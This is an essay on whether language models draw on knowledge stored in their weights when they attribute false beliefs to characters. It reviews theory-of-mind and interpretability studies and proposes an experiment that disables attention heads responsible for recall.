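To work out what Anna believes, a model surely has to recall that Rome is in Italy. The dispute is about whether it also recalls the fact that Anna gets wrong.

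### Why one's own knowledge is usually the right starting point

Because no story could list everything Anna believes, a sensible reader fills in the rest from common knowledge, roughly like this:

Anna's view = reader's view − the fact she gets wrong and what follows from it + her mistake and what follows from it

A reader would also take out anything Anna had no chance to learn but keep everything else, because people in the same society share most of their everyday beliefs.

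In one example from the paper on memo, a language model does this well. Travis, who lives in San Diego, looks up which University of California campus his friend attends and then buys a plane ticket. The researchers asked the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 whether Travis thinks she studies at Irvine. DeepSeek answered by writing a memo program, which included a table of how well driving, taking the train and flying would suit a trip to each campus. The program modelled Travis as choosing by the same table and calculated that he was probably going to Berkeley or Davis, not Irvine. The problem doesn't mention that Travis knows any Californian geography, so DeepSeek attributed its own stored knowledge to him.

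Programmers who use memo also rely mostly on shared knowledge. The 24 models in its documentation use "knows" 87 times and "thinks" 43 times. These counts are evidence about what is convenient to program, not about how minds work, but they suggest that full separate records are needed less often than shared knowledge.

Models also make errors when they use too little world knowledge. Keller and Eisenmann discuss variants of a false-belief test in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". If the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn and has no false belief. Models often attribute one anyway, but many of these errors disappear when the prompt spells out what transparency implies.

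Setting knowledge aside indiscriminately also has a drawback, which Zhang measured in role-playing models. One method had models filter a scene down to what the character could perceive before answering. This reduced leaks, but it also reduced the use of information the character was entitled to, by 29 percentage points for speech and 41 for private messages. Qwen3.8-27B reported only that someone had said something in Japanese, even when its character understood Japanese. A model that treated all its stored knowledge this way could avoid "Paris", but it could not work out which country Anna would fly to.

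### The curse of knowledge

A 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom is the best-known evidence that people's own knowledge affects their answers about others. Yongsatianchot's violin test, in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), repeats the experiment with language models.

The full design has four containers in a row: blue, purple, red and green. After moving Alice's violin out of the blue one, her sister rearranges them so that the order is red, green, purple, blue. The red container now stands where the blue one used to be. There are three versions of the story:

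- **Ignorance:** the violin is in another container, but the reader doesn't learn which.
- **Plausible knowledge:** the violin is in the red container, where Alice might look out of habit because of its position.
- **Implausible knowledge:** the violin is in the purple container, which is in a different place.

Besides the 11-point bias, people showed a 15-point plausibility effect when the true location was also a sensible place to look. One interpretation is that people's knowledge affects their answers more when they can find a reason for Alice to act on it.

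Yongsatianchot tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 with low, medium and high reasoning effort, running 90 trials of each version of the story in each of these five settings, or 1,350 in total. GPT-5 showed no bias at any effort level.

Two things other than the curse of knowledge caused GPT-4o's errors. The first was reasoning about where the violin could be, which affected 70% of its answers in the ignorance version. The second appeared when GPT-4o knew the location. It then usually either answered correctly or gave 100% to the container in the blue one's old position, as if Alice remembered the position and not the colour. In the plausible version, that container is the red one, which also holds the violin, so a model can choose the violin's true location without being influenced by knowing it. The implausible version separates the effect of position from the effect of knowledge, because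 the violin is in the purple container and a model that follows position still answers "red". GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12% to 35% and spread the rest over the others.

A perfect score from GPT-5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's training data probably covered this kind of test. When Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how people would respond, 46% to 62% of its written reasoning referred to earlier research, such as studies in which most people choose the original container. It predicted that people would give the blue container 80% to 85%, but they gave it 59% to 71%.

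The more important limit in applying this result to Anna's case is that the violin's location is given in the story, not stored in the weights. GPT-5's result shows that the model can answer a question about Alice without letting a fact from the prompt into the answer, but not whether it can do the same with a fact stored in its weights.

### The argument from errors

It is tempting to infer how models attribute beliefs from the errors they make. The argument goes like this:

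1. If belief attribution uses recall of the fact that the character gets wrong, errors will lean towards the truth.
2. Errors do lean towards the truth.
3. So belief attribution uses recall of that fact.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. Wet streets don't prove that it has rained, because a street cleaner might have passed. At best the argument is a matter of probability:

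odds after seeing the lean = odds before × P(lean if attribution uses recall) ÷ P(lean if it doesn't)

Suppose we start with even odds that attribution uses recall, and the lean has a probability of 0.9 if it does and 0.6 if it doesn't. Observing the lean then raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. The lean would be stronger evidence if the other explanations for it were weaker.

Premise 1 assumes that the correction is incomplete, but a model could recall "Paris" and replace it with "Rome" every time, and so make no errors.

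Premise 2 holds for only some tests. A lean towards the truth means that models give the true answer more often than other wrong answers, so a test can detect it only if other wrong answers are possible. The belief questions that Wang and colleagues gave to open models compare only two completions, the believed answer and the true one. Every error is therefore the true answer, and even a model that guessed at random would seem to lean towards the truth. Adding a third city as an option, such as Madrid, would fix this.

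Tests with more possible answers give mixed results on whether errors lean toward the truth. Do and colleagues' simulated pupils mostly reached the right answer to arithmetic problems as soon as a teacher objected, although countless wrong numbers were available. This is a strong lean toward the truth, but the teacher's objection encouraged it. In the reading test with false statements about Mary Wollstonecraft and others, nearly all the errors were refusals to answer. The errors with the transparent bag lean away from the truth.

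### Other reasons to answer with the truth

Where errors do favour the truth, one possible reason is that companies train assistants to correct falsehoods, and a model might do so even when nobody asked. This explanation also involves recall, because a model can't correct a mistake it doesn't recognise. It differs from simulation in that the model may represent Anna's belief accurately but respond with a correction.

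Assistant training can't be the whole explanation, because a model without it has the same problem. Pythia-2.8B, a base model, preferred the truth on about a fifth of Wang and colleagues' questions about what someone believes. Some of those errors may be random, since the test has only two options, but none can come from training in helpfulness. That training could still explain why the assistants tested with KaBLE correct users more than they correct James.

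The second rival is that the model may have good reason to doubt the report. Hardly anyone believes that the Eiffel Tower is on the Moon, so a sentence saying that Anna does is more likely to be a joke or a slip. If people who hold a belief always get reported as holding it, then:

P(Anna believes it, given the report) = b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × e)

Here b is the share of people who hold the belief, and e is the chance that such a report appears about someone who doesn't. Suppose that e is 1 in 1,000, that 1 person in 100 thinks the tower is in Rome, and that 1 in 10,000 thinks it is on the Moon. The report about Rome is then 91% likely to be right, and the one about the Moon only 9%. If the report is wrong, Anna most likely believes the truth, as most people do. A reader can therefore lean towards "Paris" without making a mistake.

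This exposes a weakness in the imaginary-entity control. Nobody has views about the Velden Tower, so there is less reason to doubt that Anna thinks it is in Rome. Some of the difference between the two towers may therefore reflect reasonable doubt rather than a failure to set knowledge aside. That part still counts as contamination by the definition used here, since the stored fact changes the answer, but it wouldn't be a flaw in the model. A story can remove the doubt by having the narrator confirm the belief, for instance by describing Anna at the airport in Rome, asking for directions to the tower. That reduces e to almost zero, and both reports become nearly certain.

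Models may also misunderstand which question they have to answer. Nguyen and Salim's results suggest that this causes many errors with users' beliefs, because telling models not to check facts removed most of those errors. It can't be the main cause in Zhang's scenes, because models used the secret even where they had correctly stated the character's limits. They also revealed the secret when nobody asked for it, as when one character complained of not understanding a word, then mentioned the parking lot. The rate at which they did so was 53 points above guessing when a companion asked only whether the character had caught what someone said, and 50 points above when the companion asked what to do next.

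Those secrets were in the prompt, so a model could have copied them without recalling anything from its weights. Zhang's results also depend heavily on format. Changing only the layout of the scene's data raised Gemma-4-31B's rate for speech that the character couldn't hear from 0 to 62 points. In Qwen3.8-27B, a different character description raised that rate from 9 to 68. Two tests that each use a single format could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

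### What a perfect score would leave open

Even if a model never gave the truth in place of a character's belief, recall could still be involved. The model might recall "Paris" and then correct it completely, as both simulation and inhibition allow. Or recall might lower the probability of "Rome" while "Rome" remains the most likely answer every time. People who would easily pass Sally's test still show the curse of knowledge when they have to give percentages. GPT-5 also gave percentages, but it wrote them after reasoning, so they don't reveal the probabilities it computed internally.

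There is better evidence that a model doesn't need to recall a contested fact to attribute a belief. Steele and colleagues' models correctly answered questions about what a character thought was the colour of a made-up cup, though they had no stored facts about the cup. If attribution always began by retrieving the true answer from the weights, it should have failed here. When a model does have the fact stored, it may still recall it, either as part of attributing the belief or alongside it.

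Testing this requires interfering with the model's recall and checking whether its answer about Anna changes. If "Rome" becomes more likely, the stored fact was making that answer less likely. If "Rome" becomes less likely, the model was using "Paris" to reach it, which would be surprising because none of the three human accounts clearly predicts it. If nothing changes, the stored fact probably had no effect, provided that the interference prevented recall.

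### An experiment to separate the accounts

The experiment would vary four things, which gives 16 conditions.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Entity | The Eiffel Tower, or the imaginary Velden Tower |
| Question | Where Anna thinks it is, or where it is |
| Mistake | Plausible (Rome), or absurd (the Moon) |
| Recall heads | Working, or disabled |

Asking both questions follows the logic of a test that Phillips and Norby propose. A participant sees bananas hidden in two rooms, while another agent can see into only one. The participant must predict where the agent will look and also fetch the bananas. Predicting correctly demonstrates tracking, and succeeding at both tasks demonstrates separation.

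Since contributions to logits add up, logits are a better measure here than probabilities:

margin = logit of the believed place − logit of "Paris"

contamination in logits = margin for the Velden Tower − margin for the Eiffel Tower

In the earlier worked example for copying and recall, "Rome" led "Paris" by 3 for the Eiffel Tower and by 7 for the Velden Tower, so contamination was 4. If recall caused all of it, disabling the recall heads should raise the Eiffel Tower's margin to 7 and reduce contamination to zero. The experimenter would also record the logit of "Madrid", to check that the logit of "Paris" is higher because Paris is the tower's true location and not just because it is a city.

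The procedure would be as follows.

1. Find the attention heads that carry stored locations to the end of the sentence, using other landmarks and prompts with no beliefs in them.
2. Disable these heads and confirm that the model can no longer answer "Where is the Eiffel Tower?"
3. Confirm that the model can still copy, by stating that the Velden Tower is in Rome and asking where it is.
4. Run all 16 conditions, with several layouts and with equal numbers of randomly chosen heads disabled for comparison.
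5. Repeat everything with a base model and with the assistant trained from it.

Disabling recall without damaging copying seems feasible. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work from 2025 which found that stored facts and facts from the prompt use largely distinct attention circuits and coexist instead of directly suppressing each other. Campregher and colleagues also confirmed that adjusting particular heads shifts the balance between the two. But other heads might take over from the disabled ones, so the check in step 2 matters. It should use the same sentence structure as the questions about Anna.

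Disabling general recall heads would probably also stop the model from recalling that Rome is in Italy, so this version can't test derived beliefs. A narrower method would leave the heads working and replace the model's internal state at the words "Eiffel Tower" with its state at "Velden Tower". Early layers add facts about a landmark at its name, so the swap should remove the tower's location but not the fact that Rome is in Italy. The experimenter would have to make the swap everywhere the name appears, including in the question.

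The accounts make different predictions about what Anna thinks.

| Account | Does the stored fact weaken "Rome"? | With recall disabled | Absurd mistakes | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with incomplete correction | Yes | The effect disappears | No clear prediction | "Paris" stays fully active internally, even when the answer is right |
| True belief by default, then inhibition | Yes, if inhibition is incomplete | The effect disappears | No clear prediction | "Paris" is less active than after a sentence about Anna's poster of the tower |
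| Separate records | No | No change | Same as plausible ones | Changing the stored fact never changes the answer about Anna |
| Habit of correcting falsehoods | Yes | The effect disappears | Worse if the falsehood is more obvious | Much weaker in base models |
| Reasonable doubt about the report | Yes | Doubt remains about the Moon | Much worse, even for the Velden Tower | Disappears when the narrator confirms the belief |
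| Answering the wrong question | Yes | The effect disappears | Same as plausible ones | Disappears when the question is clearer |

When the model is asked where the tower really is, all six accounts predict that it will answer "Paris" with the recall heads working and lose that answer with them disabled, so this question mainly checks whether the intervention worked.

Disabling recall would distinguish separate records from the other accounts but wouldn't distinguish most of the others from each other. A model that can't recall "Paris" also can't correct Anna, and if it answers the wrong question, it can only answer "Rome". The absurd mistakes, the base model and the narrator's confirmation are meant to separate those accounts. Simulation and inhibition are the hardest to tell apart because they differ only internally. Inhibition requires the model to suppress "Paris", at least when it answers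 correctly, while simulation doesn't. The probe studies of role-play mostly found the stored fact intact, which slightly favours simulation or separate records, but they measured models speaking as a character, not reporting what a character thinks.

### What existing studies cover

No study has run the full design, but several cover parts of it.

| Part of the design | Closest evidence | What it lacks |
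|---|---|---|
| Real facts, both questions, heads working | Wang and colleagues | A third possible answer and an imaginary entity |
| Imaginary objects, both questions, heads working | Steele and colleagues | A stored fact for comparison |
| Real compared with imaginary entities | The reading test; Lee and colleagues' survey respondents | Characters with false beliefs |
| Plausible compared with implausible locations | Birch and Bloom in people; Yongsatianchot in models | A truth stored in the weights |
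| Altered heads, question about reality | Campregher and colleagues | Heads that carry the fact, not ones that oppose copying |
| Recall heads disabled, question about belief | None | |

Wang and colleagues came closest to filling the empty cell but deliberately avoided it. When they searched for heads involved in belief, they excluded those strongly associated with general knowledge. They also required that disabling the chosen heads lower plain fact recall by no more than 10 percentage points. The three heads they disabled in Pythia-1B to raise accuracy on beliefs to 100% are therefore ones the model can largely do without when it recalls a fact. If these three heads oppose copying while other heads supply the true fact, disabling those other heads should also remove the errors.

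Pythia-2.8B would be a good model to start with. Chughtai and colleagues did most of their work on fact recall in it, so researchers already know roughly where the heads are. It also makes enough errors about what people believe that an improvement would be visible. It has had no assistant training, which rules out a trained habit of correction. Outside researchers can't disable heads in closed models such as GPT-5, so they can run only the conditions that leave the heads working.
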